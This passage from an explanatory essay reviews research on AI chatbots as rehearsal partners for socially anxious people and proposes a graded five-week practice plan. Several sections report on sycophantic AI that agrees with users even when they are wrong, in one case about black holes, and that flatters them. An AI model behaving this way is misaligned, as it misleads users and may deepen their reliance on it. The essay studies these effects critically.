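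However, GPT-6 Luna pushed back just as often when the assistant had agreed with the user. Real users did so only 8% of the time. Luna was mostly correcting errors. In one conversation, a real user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. Like real users, the Claude models pushed back more when the assistant disagreed with them, but like Luna, they also pushed back more when the assistant was wrong.

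These exchanges were about facts and opinions, and nobody in them risked being snubbed. But if the woman's simulated colleague behaves like GPT-6 Luna, it will argue when her figures are wrong and give way when they are right. Her real colleague chose the supplier and may snap at her whether or not her figures are right.

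## Do anxious users move on to people or stay with the AI?

Suppose the woman on the purchasing team speaks up on Thursday and it goes reasonably well. Six months later, she may be objecting in meetings without rehearsing, or she may be rehearsing with the AI every evening, even for phone calls she used to make without preparing. Gentle practice with the AI helps only if she goes on to need it less, and nobody can tell from one good meeting whether she will.

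### Stepping stone or displacement

People who favor gentle practice predict that users will leave the AI behind as they get used to talking to people. Critics predict displacement, in which contact with the AI replaces contact with people. The psychologist Ashleigh Golden allows for both in The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people’s relationships* (2026). Golden thinks a chatbot can be a "pre-processing space" where someone turns a messy feeling into something they can take to their partner, but she sees a risk that they will talk to the chatbot instead of their partner.

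To tell the predictions apart, researchers would need to follow the same users for months and record their contact with other people and with the AI.

| What researchers could record | Stepping stone | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with people | Become more frequent | Become less frequent |
| Practice with the AI | Tapers off, or moves on to harder situations | Continues or grows, often with the same situations |
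| Expected chance of rejection by people | Falls as real encounters go well | Stays high, because there are few real encounters |

Most studies record things that are easier to measure, such as hours of use or loneliness, but neither shows whether anxious users move on to people. Someone who stops using a chatbot may have started talking to people instead or may have got bored. An AI that eases loneliness may make a shy person more willing to go to a party, but it may also remove their main reason for going.

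### What Character.AI users report

On Character.AI, people chat with invented characters, including friends, romantic partners and therapists. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used it, and 237 of them also donated their chats, a total of 464,687 messages. The study, which is not by the team that built VChatter, has since appeared in Nature Human Behaviour. Only 12% of the participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

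People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, which the survey measured with six questions on life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. The difference was about as large as the one between single people and people in relationships. People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and told them more about themselves. But the chatbots didn't seem to make up for the lack of friends, since a small social network was linked to lower well-being to about the same degree whether or not people used chatbots mainly for company.

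Among people who used chatbots mainly for reasons other than companionship, heavier use went with higher well-being. Among those who came for companionship, the study's coefficients imply that well-being barely varied with use. The gap between the two groups therefore widens with use because the first group scores higher. Disclosure looks more worrying, since companionship users who confided more reported lower well-being. But both patterns appeared only when the researchers grouped people by the main reason they gave for using chatbots, and not by how they described them.

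Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) raises the possibility of a vicious circle in which people with few friends turn to an AI, see others even less and become lonelier. It also says that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small networks. But the paper's coefficients suggest that heavier use was associated with higher well-being, most clearly among people with small networks.

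The vicious circle may exist, but a survey taken at one moment can't show it. Suppose that half of 200 users are socially anxious, that the anxious users score 4 for well-being and the rest score 5, and that chatbots have no effect on anybody. If 30 of the anxious users and 10 of the others seek companionship from chatbots, those 40 will average 4.25 and everyone else about 4.56. Companionship would appear to lower well-being only because anxious users were more likely to seek it. The survey accounted for age, gender and relationship status, among other things, but not for social anxiety.

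*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. About a quarter of those 439 had stopped using the chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described the chatbot as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them and tended to confide in them more.

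People who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey also spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers see this as consistent with chatbots displacing time with people, but they asked about that time only in the second survey, so they can't show that it had gone down. Less time with others would also account for only a tiny difference in well-being, about 0.02 standard deviations for someone one standard deviation more involved with chatbots. The abstract describes lower contact as the main explanation for the link between chatbot involvement and well-being, but the part of the link that contact didn't explain was larger, though not statistically significant. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't take the second survey, and the heaviest users were less likely to return.

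### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Random assignment avoids the question of which came first, because chance decides who uses what. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, one for each combination of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice).

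By the end of the trial, participants were on average very slightly less lonely, but they also socialized very slightly less with people. Everyone used ChatGPT, so there was no group without it for comparison, and the time of year could explain either change. Comparisons between the groups in the trial are more trustworthy. After adjustment for time spent, voice users ended up a little less lonely than text users, and people given personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own. Neither the kind of chatbot nor the topic had a clear average effect on how much people socialized.

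The trial is better known for another result: people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But this is only a correlation, even though the trial was randomized, because participants chose how long to talk. Their averages ranged from one to 28 minutes a day. The analysis accounts for how lonely and sociable people were at the start, which rules out the the simplest alternative explanation, that people who were already lonelier and less sociable used ChatGPT more. It can't rule out that people whose month went badly talked to ChatGPT more.

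The measure of socializing was also poorly suited to detecting small improvements. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used the Lubben scale, which measures how many relatives and friends a person is in touch with and can rely on. A shy man who asked a colleague to lunch for the first time in years would probably get the same score as before.

Encouragement from a chatbot may not be enough to make users socialize more. An AI classifier judged that about 15% of ChatGPT's messages in text chats suggested social activities and 23% reminded users of the value of human connection. Both were more common in text than in voice, but text users socialized no more than voice users.

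Another month-long trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), compared an AI that sought a relationship with the user to one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood slightly at first, but the benefit wore off with repeated use. After a month, there was no discernible difference between the two versions' effects on emotional or social health. A month of friendly AI therefore seems to neither help nor harm ordinary users much. But neither trial focused on socially anxious people, who may be much more attracted to a partner that can't reject them.

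### When human company takes more effort

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether agreeable AI changes how people experience human company. Over three weeks, 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations with an AI about personal dilemmas or had no assigned AI. The AI groups all used the same model, but it supported one group's views, stayed neutral with another, and challenged a third.

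People who used the agreeable AI spent as much time with others as people who used the neutral one, but they were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70. They also came to feel almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral AI. This smaller gap seemed to account for some of the lower satisfaction, perhaps because people were comparing their friends with the AI.

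The difference in satisfaction is small and came from an exploratory measure. The group without an AI completed only the first and last surveys, so it has no weekly ratings to compare with the others. We therefore don't know whether the agreeable AI made human company less satisfying or the neutral one made it more satisfying.

In another of the team's experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem once with an agreeable or a neutral AI, then imagined taking the same problem to a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the agreeable AI expected to need more effort to make this person understand, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, but the second could be a problem for rehearsal. If the woman has explained her objection ten times to a chatbot that agrees with her, she may feel on Thursday morning that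 she has already dealt with it.

These conversations were about advice, not practice for a social encounter. Ibrahim and colleagues also found no sign that the longer trial's main effects were stronger in people with weaker social ties, and they didn't test whether social anxiety made a difference. Someone who already finds socializing hard might be more easily discouraged, or might get so little satisfaction from it that the AI has no effect.

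If agreeable AI displaces people, users may start asking less of their friends long before they see them less often. After three weeks, participants were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the agreeable AI as to someone close to them.

### Hailey and ChatGPT

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s who began using ChatGPT in 2024 because her boss recommended it for customer emails. Two years later she was using it for about 90% of her professional emails. She also uploaded conversations with a man she was dating, asked whether he was losing interest, and requested a reply that would seem "natural, not too eager". She consulted it several times a day during a breakup or while waiting to hear from graduate schools, but could go days without it in calmer periods.

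Hailey still saw her friends often, but she had moved much of her reassurance-seeking to ChatGPT. She knew chatbots flatter people and told it not to "sugarcoat" its answers, yet she would then ask, "Are you just saying that?" She had once been able to write an essay in a few hours after a night out, but now she stared at the screen. When her therapist asked whether she had lost the ability or the confidence, she decided it was mostly the confidence.

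Hailey had generalized anxiety disorder and depression, not social anxiety disorder, though a socially anxious person might go the same way. The report is based on what she told her therapist and what the therapist observed, without any standardized measurements. She had also doubted herself and sought reassurance long before she had ChatGPT. Her case can't establish that ChatGPT made her less confident or show how many users end up like her.

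### Anxiety first, dependence later

The study of Chinese adolescents mentioned earlier tried to establish, in a larger group, whether poor mental health or dependence on AI came first. It used a cross-lagged design, measuring mental health and dependence on AI more than once. Researchers could then test whether anxious adolescents became more dependent than others who started out equally dependent, and whether dependent adolescents became more anxious than others who started out equally anxious. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse.

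*Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* contrasts the one-way result with research on internet addiction, where the influence seems to run both ways. Adolescents with more symptoms used AI more to escape from their feelings and to meet social needs. These motives were associated with greater dependence and explained part of the link.

This is the pattern in the invented example of 200 users, where anxious people seek out the AI and it does them no measurable harm. It makes the Character.AI correlations less alarming, but it doesn't rule out displacement, because the study tracked symptoms and not time spent with people. A boy who stops going to parties may feel no more anxious than before, and perhaps less, because he is avoiding what made him anxious.

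There is less evidence about social anxiety specifically. Nagata and colleagues cite a study of adults in which social anxiety was associated with problematic use of conversational AI, apparently through loneliness and rumination. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, includes another study linking social anxiety to emotional dependence on AI. Both findings fit the idea that anxious users stay because they want company, but research on internet use more broadly suggests that safety may matter more.

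Benner (2026), in *Relationship Between Social Anxiety and Problematic Internet Use*, summarizes a survey of 537 adults in Chile by Hansen and colleagues. The researchers asked about safety behaviors, such as scrolling on a phone to look busy or sending a meme to avoid writing a longer reply, and about going online to feel connected. Both helped explain why socially anxious people had more trouble controlling their internet use, but the safety behaviors explained five times as much. The researchers measured each with only three questions, at a single point in time, and the survey wasn't about AI. If the result carries over to AI, the safety that leads anxious people to start practicing with a gentle AI is also what is most likely to keep them using it instead of moving on to people.

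### Users who went back to their friends, and one who didn't

Some users take what they practiced to other people. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, a widowed man describes how his conversations with a friend kept fizzling out. He picked a fictional character who resembled her and practiced what he wanted to say to her. "It did help to get my thoughts in order," he said. Supporters of gentle practice have something like this in mind, and many of the teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey also said they had used practiced skills in real life.

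A young woman in the same study no longer saw a need for a circle of friends because "Replika is enough for me". She had tried to put people first, but it never really worked, and she would end up alone in bed, chatting with Replika. The man had a particular friend to go back to and knew what he wanted to say, which may be why the chatbot remained a bridge for him, though two interviews can't show this.

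The study also compared Reddit posts by 1,984 Replika users, from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum, with posts by similar people who didn't use it. The share of posts that expressed loneliness rose by roughly half a percentage point more among the Replika users. Replika may have made them lonelier, but people may also write more about loneliness once they have joined a forum about artificial companions, and many had probably been using Replika for some time before they posted there.

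Other evidence is more encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* cites short-term experiments, including one by De Freitas and colleagues, in which AI companions made people feel less lonely. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) reports on people who used an AI designed for mental health support, some for as long as a year. Their anxiety and depression eased, and they reported more social support and better social interactions. The paper suggests that an AI can help by drawing users' attention to the friends and relatives they already have. But this was a pilot without random assignment, so some of these people might have improved without the AI.

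The randomized diary trial suggested earlier could settle much of this question if the volunteers were socially anxious and kept their diaries for several months. The control group could play word games for the same amount of time, as in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). The researchers would then withdraw the AI and see whether its users kept talking to people.

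The woman on the purchasing team could keep a simpler record of her own, noting every rehearsal on one page and every time she disagreed with someone in person on another. If the first page is full and the second is blank after two months, the chatbot hasn't helped her move on to disagreeing with people, however calm she feels.

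## How to set the difficulty of an AI practice partner

A practice partner can be hard to talk to in several ways, and an anxious user may dread only one of them. Someone who fears being boring learns little from a partner that argues with her, but might learn something from one that stops asking questions. Whoever sets the difficulty first needs to know what the user expects to go wrong.

### Seven settings

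| Setting | Easy version | Hard version | A fear it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Friendly, thanks the user | Flat and businesslike | "People will be cold to me" |
| Reply delay | Answers at once | Leaves a message unanswered for hours | "Silence means they're angry" |
| Interest | Asks follow-up questions | Gives one-word answers, changes the subject | "I'll bore them" |
| Disagreement | Comes round after one good reason | Keeps its view and raises new objections | "I won't be able to defend what I said" |
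| Interruption | Lets the user finish | Cuts in mid-sentence | "I'll lose my thread and freeze" |
| Refusal | Says yes | Says no, or ends the conversation | "They won't even discuss it" |
| Negative judgment | Makes no comment on the user | Criticizes what she said or how she said it | "They'll think I'm stupid" |

These settings describe how hard it is to talk to somebody, while Zaboski and colleagues' five properties of friction concern the difficulty of getting a doubt settled. Some of the settings need more than text. Typed messages can't be interrupted, so a user who fears losing her train of thought if interrupted has to practice aloud. Delay, though, matters mostly in texting.

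Software can make a practice partner less friendly, with fairly predictable effects on the user. In *Controlling Social Stress in Virtual Reality Environments*, Hartanto, Kampmann and colleagues (2014) gave 24 students job interviews with a virtual interviewer and changed the share of unfriendly lines every four minutes. A friendly interviewer asked why the student wanted the job, while an unfriendly one asked "Are you sure you want to work for our company?" On average, students rated their anxiety 3.0 out of 10 and spoke for about three of the four minutes when every line was friendly, compared with 5.4 and 51 seconds when every line was unfriendly. Anxiety fell to about 4.3 when the interviewer returned to an even mixture.

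When the interviewer was entirely friendly, the more socially anxious students felt no more anxious than the others. They were clearly more anxious only when the interviewer turned unfriendly. A partner that is always pleasant may therefore never provoke the fear the user came to work on.

Hartanto and colleagues mention treatment manuals that recommend anxiety of 5 to 7 out of 10 during exposure. Their harshest interviewer raised students' anxiety only to the bottom of that range, although the researchers hadn't selected the students for social anxiety. On the inhibitory-learning account, such a target is at best a rough guide, since a strange headset could raise a user's anxiety to 6 without teaching them anything about people.

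### A kind coach and a difficult partner

An AI coach can encourage the user before and after a conversation in which the practice partner is curt with her. The two roles should stay separate, because if the partner, playing a cold colleague, breaks off to comfort her, she learns that his coldness won't last. Hornstein and colleagues' experiments with photos suggest that the coach's support needn't remove the outcome she fears.

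The coach shouldn't promise that the real conversation will go well. It has never met the colleague, and a promise weakens the user's prediction that the conversation will go badly before the conversation can test it. The National Social Anxiety Center's *Inhibitory Learning in Exposure Therapy for Social Anxiety and Other Anxiety-Related Disorders* similarly advises clinicians against getting a client to reason beforehand that humiliation is unlikely at a party full of friends, or to rehearse consoling thoughts in case it happens.

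The experimental support for this advice is modest. In *Cognitive Restructuring Before Exposure Therapy or Behavioral Experiments*, Johnco, Norberg and colleagues (2025) gave 249 adults with a fear of public speaking one intensive exposure session. One group tested their predictions by speaking and then discussed how wrong they had been. A second group challenged their predictions before speaking, and a third spoke without examining predictions. The first group changed their expectations more than the second and needed less time. Their anxiety also fell slightly more, but that difference could be due to chance. Both improved more than the third group.

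An occasional reassuring word from the coach probably does little harm. Leaving out the user's predictions, as ordinary role-play with a chatbot does, seems to be a bigger mistake. A better coach would ask the woman on the purchasing team what she thinks her colleague will do, how likely that is, and how she will know if it happens. It can safely promise things the software controls, such as that she can stop at any time.

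The review afterwards would go better if the coach could read the transcript, which VChatter's coach couldn't do. If a user remembers the conversation as a disaster, she and the coach can check what the partner actually said. A few questions are enough, since a long review could turn into the post-mortem that keeps social anxiety going.

### A trial of graded interviewer reactions

A Korean trial may show whether difficult reactions add anything to practice. *Virtual reality exposure therapy with graded interviewer reactions for public speaking anxiety* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to recruit 92 students with high public speaking anxiety from one university in Ulsan. Each would attend three virtual job interviews, two days apart. Half would face an interviewer who becomes less friendly each time, and the other half would hear the same questions as automated voice prompts,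 with no reaction to their answers.

| Session | Question | Graded interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduce yourself | Nods, then invites the student to relax and speak comfortably |
| 2 | Describe your strengths and weaknesses | Keeps a neutral face, looks through the application and says "Hmm… I see" |
| 3 | Explain two memorable news stories | Looks tired, sighs, whispers to another interviewer, then complains that the student is hard to hear and asks for more detail |

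Students have 20 seconds to prepare and a minute to answer. Both groups then do a two-minute coping exercise, which is positive self-talk in the first session, accepting worries in the second and relaxation in the third. The main outcome is public speaking anxiety, measured with a 17-item questionnaire at the start, after each session, and 6 and 12 weeks later. Kim and colleagues will also measure social anxiety, fear of negative evaluation, heart rate and sweating, and will analyze the students' movements and voices.

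The trial was due to finish recruiting at the end of 2025, so the last follow-up should have taken place around the end of March 2026. No results appear to have been published yet.

Even a clear result wouldn't show whether an agreeable partner holds people back. The comparison group's interviewer doesn't react, so students in the other group might benefit simply from having somebody respond. The reactions also always come in the same order, so the trial can't separate the effect of the sighing from that of the nodding, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A third group whose interviewer stayed friendly throughout would have tested the question much more directly.

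The students also speak for only about three minutes in total, so if the graded interviewer does no better than the voice prompts, the reason may be too little practice. Nobody will watch the students in a real interview, but in the follow-up they will report whether they have given presentations or had interviews since the training, and whether it helped.

### A five-week practice plan

Suppose the woman on the purchasing team has five weeks before the next supplier decision and wants to be able to object to it. The numbers in her plan are invented to show how the steps fit together.

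She first writes down a prediction that could prove wrong: "If I disagree with a colleague, there is an 80% chance that they will end the conversation." Craske and colleagues warn clinicians that predicting one will "get anxious" isn't enough. She probably will get anxious, and she would learn nothing about her colleagues from that.

She also needs to decide what counts as ending the conversation. *Positive and negative affect influence learning during exposure therapy* (Rosenberg, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which socially anxious patients usually defined rejection by things they could observe, such as an explicit remark or a facial expression. They rated its likelihood from 0 to 100 before each exposure and again afterwards, the second time imagining that they would repeat the exercise. For the woman, a colleague ends the conversation by refusing to discuss the matter,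 walking off, or turning back to the screen while she is talking, but not by merely seeming irritated.

Each week she has three conversations with the AI, a number she sets in advance. She says her side aloud, in a different place each week, because calm learned in one room may not carry over to another. Within two days she tries the matching task with a real colleague.

| Week | AI practice partner | Task with a real colleague | Her forecast | Did the colleague end the conversation? |
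|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warm, disagrees once and then comes round | Suggest a different café from the one a friendly colleague has picked | 80% | No |
| 2 | Gives short, slow replies and keeps its view | Question a figure in someone's spreadsheet | 56% | No |
| 3 | Interrupts and raises a new objection each time | Disagree about a delivery date with someone who is busy | 39% | Yes |
| 4 | Refuses to discuss the matter in some conversations, without warning | Tell one teammate that she would choose another supplier | 57% | No |
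| 5 | Criticizes her judgment and may end the conversation | Object in the meeting | 40% | No |

Her forecast implied that about four of the five conversations would end early, and one did. If the true chance were 80% each time, the probability of seeing at most one early ending would be less than 1%. The forecasts in the table follow the earlier learning rule, with the same rate of 0.3, and she finishes at 28%. The rule treats all five tasks as equally risky, but her actual forecast would probably jump before the meeting, because more people will be watching.

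The order of events matters too. If the one bad conversation had come in week 5, the same five outcomes would have left her at 43%. This suggests that after a rejection she should try another small task with a person fairly soon rather than take a break.

She should also write down what happened next. Perhaps the busy colleague said "Not now" but answered her question by email that afternoon. She then learns something about how bad a rejection is, as well as how often it happens.

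Suppose she had done only the AI half of the plan, with a partner that never ended the conversation. Suppose also that she is unsure whether her colleagues end four in five such conversations or one in five. A real colleague is four times as likely to keep talking in the second case (80% against 20%), so each conversation that continues is good evidence for it. The chatbot would keep talking in either case, so she learns nothing about her colleagues from its agreement, however many times she rehearses. She may feel a little calmer, but she has as much reason as before to expect her colleagues to end 80% of these conversations.

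A chatbot that ended one conversation in five would have the same limitation, because the designer or the user chooses that figure. But it would let her test a different prediction, such as "If someone cuts me off, I won't be able to say another word." She could find out in week 4 whether that is true with the AI, and would then have some practice at recovering before a person cuts her off. The AI practice mainly tests what she can do, so she tests what other people do through the tasks with colleagues.

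A level should count as finished only when the user has done the task in real life. If that task is too frightening, they could pick a smaller disagreement with an easier person. Ten more rehearsals would postpone the real attempt.

### Who sets the level

It makes sense for the user to set the difficulty, since she has to bear it, but an anxious user left to herself may stay at the easiest level for months. The students who used VChatter, for example, tended to ask for gentleness or patience. A therapist can encourage her to try harder levels, but many users don't have one.

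Software could instead decide when the user moves to the next level. Chard and van Zalk describe a virtual-reality study in which participants moved on once their anxiety had halved across three attempts in a row, or if they were calm enough before starting. This rule is easy to automate, but with an agreeable partner, anxiety may halve quickly because nothing can go wrong, and the user would advance without having tested anything. It might be better if the software suggested the next level after she reports a real task, and she could accept it or ask for a smaller step.

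If the partner softens whenever the user hesitates or sounds upset, hesitating brings her relief and could become another safety behavior. Changing the difficulty only between conversations avoids this.

Not everyone agrees that difficulty should rise steadily. *Development of ‘learn to dare!’* describes a program for anxious children that deliberately begins with a difficult experiment, so that the first lesson is a strong one. *Does prediction error during exposure relate to clinical outcomes* lists less predictable sequences as one way to make exposure more surprising. But the children have a trainer to guide them, while somebody practicing alone can leave at any time, and has good reason to leave if her first partner is hostile. A compromise is to raise the general level gradually but keep individual conversations unpredictable, as in week 4 of the plan.

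### Realism, harshness and consent

Making a partner harsher doesn't necessarily make it more realistic. In the study by Hartanto and colleagues, one of the unfriendly interviewers said an applicant was "not so serious about working here", which few employers would say aloud. People in offices usually reject an idea indirectly, for example by saying they have another call. A user who rehearses with an exaggerated bully may also go into the real conversation expecting worse than before.

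She can describe how the colleague has behaved and ask the AI to act the same way. Threats or remarks about her appearance add nothing to a rehearsal about suppliers. The AI can also be difficult without being unpleasant, for example by asking for the figures she has left out.

Users should consent to the range of things that might happen in this kind of practice. They can agree that the partner may interrupt, criticize them or end the conversation, but they don't need to know when it will, so the exercise keeps some uncertainty. This consent distinguishes a person who asks for an awkward reaction, as patients do in social mishap exposures, from someone who meets contempt from a chatbot she thought would help her.

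But warning people isn't enough. *Immersive Virtual Reality–Assisted Therapy for Distressing Voices in Psychosis* reports on a trial in which people who hear distressing voices confronted a virtual character representing the voice. They knew beforehand to expect anxiety, yet some panicked, cried or felt sick, and one described having "a bit of my control" taken away. The strength of the reactions often surprised the therapists, who sometimes had to adapt or delay the treatment.

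A rude simulated colleague is much easier to face, and these patients had a different, more severe illness. But if trained therapists can misjudge how someone will react, software can too. The user needs a word or button that immediately ends the scene and brings back the coach. The coach can then ask whether she would like to try an easier version soon, so that she doesn't only practice leaving.

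### General assistants and dedicated tools

Unless a user mentions that she is anxious, an ordinary AI assistant treats her tenth request for the same scene like any other request and a polished script as a good result. Torous makes the more general point in *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use* that chatbots don't understand the psychiatric condition a user may have.

The woman could tell a general assistant to play the colleague, keep his view unless she offers a new fact, end some conversations without warning, and drop the role if she types "stop". This is worth trying, but Zaboski and colleagues caution that models follow such instructions imperfectly and that a distressed user can simply open a new chat without them. They also point out that adjusting and testing the settings can itself become a ritual. In her case, that could delay talking to the real colleague.

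A dedicated tool could do some of this reliably. It could ask for a prediction before every conversation, limit the number of rehearsals, and hold back the next level until the user has reported doing a real task. It could also decide which conversations will end badly without telling her. A careful designer might add the safeguards that Wang and colleagues used with ImaginalExpoBot. They presented it as a supplement to therapy, told users where to find mental health support, and had licensed therapists available in case somebody became more anxious. But their study lasted only two weeks, and a company with a million users may not pay for the same safeguards.

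The American Psychological Association's November 2025 health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps suggests that practicing social introductions with a chatbot might be a reasonable addition to therapy for social anxiety, as long as clinicians remind patients that they must eventually practice with people. The advisory also warns about sycophancy, and about reassurance-seeking in people with anxiety or OCD.

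The advisory is slightly more favorable to purpose-built apps than to general chatbots. Some studies have linked such apps to lower anxiety and loneliness, while research on general chatbots has used methods too weak for firm conclusions. The advisory also notes that even purpose-built apps lack large, high-quality trials, and that regulators don't check most wellness apps for safety or effectiveness. A label such as "social anxiety coach" is therefore little evidence that an app is safe or effective.

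The APA recommends that developers limit an AI's memory so that users don't come to feel they have a continuing relationship with it. This is awkward for a practice tool. The therapists who tried ImaginalExpoBot wanted it to build on what users had told it before, and a coach can't compare predictions across five weeks if it doesn't store them. Designers could have the coach store the table of predictions and outcomes while the practice partner starts afresh each time, or the user could keep the table on paper.

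### When to stop and when to see a clinician

A practice session should end when the user has completed the conversations she planned, whether or not she feels calm. Craske and colleagues likewise continue an exposure for as long as it takes to test the prediction. They also cite their own study of people afraid of heights, in which one exposure every two days worked as well in the long run as repeated exposures every day. More practice isn't always better, and a fixed number of conversations is a useful limit for someone who wants to keep rehearsing until a sentence feels right.

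The program should end, or at least change, if she isn't doing the real tasks. If she has rehearsed for two weeks and avoided both conversations with colleagues, a third week with the AI is probably not what she needs. The APA's signs of over-reliance include preferring the chatbot to people, hiding its use and spending excessive time with it. The APA advises users to seek professional help if their chatbot use interferes with their life, work or safety.

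Some people should speak to a clinician before they begin. Kim and colleagues excluded students with suicidal thoughts, major depression or panic disorder, and Wang and colleagues excluded people with severe symptoms, so their studies can't establish whether practice is safe or harmful for these groups. Anyone having suicidal thoughts needs a crisis service or a clinician rather than a chatbot, which the APA considers too unpredictable in a crisis.

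Persistent low mood is another reason to get help. Rosenberg and colleagues analyzed a trial in which 41 patients with social anxiety or panic disorder rated their expectations before and after exposure. Patients with more negative emotion generally revised strong expectations less. A depressed user might complete all five tasks, see four go well, and still expect to be rejected. A therapist could notice this and work on both the low mood and the anxiety.

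A clinician will also want to know how she has been using the AI. Torous's team asked more than 100 mental health clinicians how they would respond to a man who had left a helpful support group and was talking to a chatbot for hours every night. Most were curious, but many didn't ask how much he used it or in what pattern. Torous recommends asking about both, as well as what the patient discusses with the chatbot, what the patient gets out of it, and whether it is replacing something that used to help. The woman could answer several of these questions from her table of rehearsals and real conversations.

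### Phasing out the AI

For patients who keep asking AI for reassurance, Zaboski and colleagues propose cutting back in steps. The patient first allows herself one question, with no follow-ups or rewording. She then makes small decisions before consulting the AI, later makes them without consulting it at all, and finally does the same with bigger decisions. Nobody has tested these steps yet, but they adapt easily to rehearsal:

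- have one practice conversation instead of three,
- decide what to say before opening the AI,
- talk to the colleague first and use the AI only to record what happened, and
- record it without the AI.

She can start with small disagreements and leave the meetings until last. Zaboski and colleagues warn that patients who stop asking an AI for reassurance may seek it from search engines, online forums or relatives instead. If the woman gives up the chatbot but has her sister listen to the same two sentences every night, she is still rehearsing to relieve her anxiety.

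She doesn't have to give up AI altogether. If she wants to ask for a raise next year, rehearsing once beforehand is ordinary preparation, as long as she decides on that limit before she starts.
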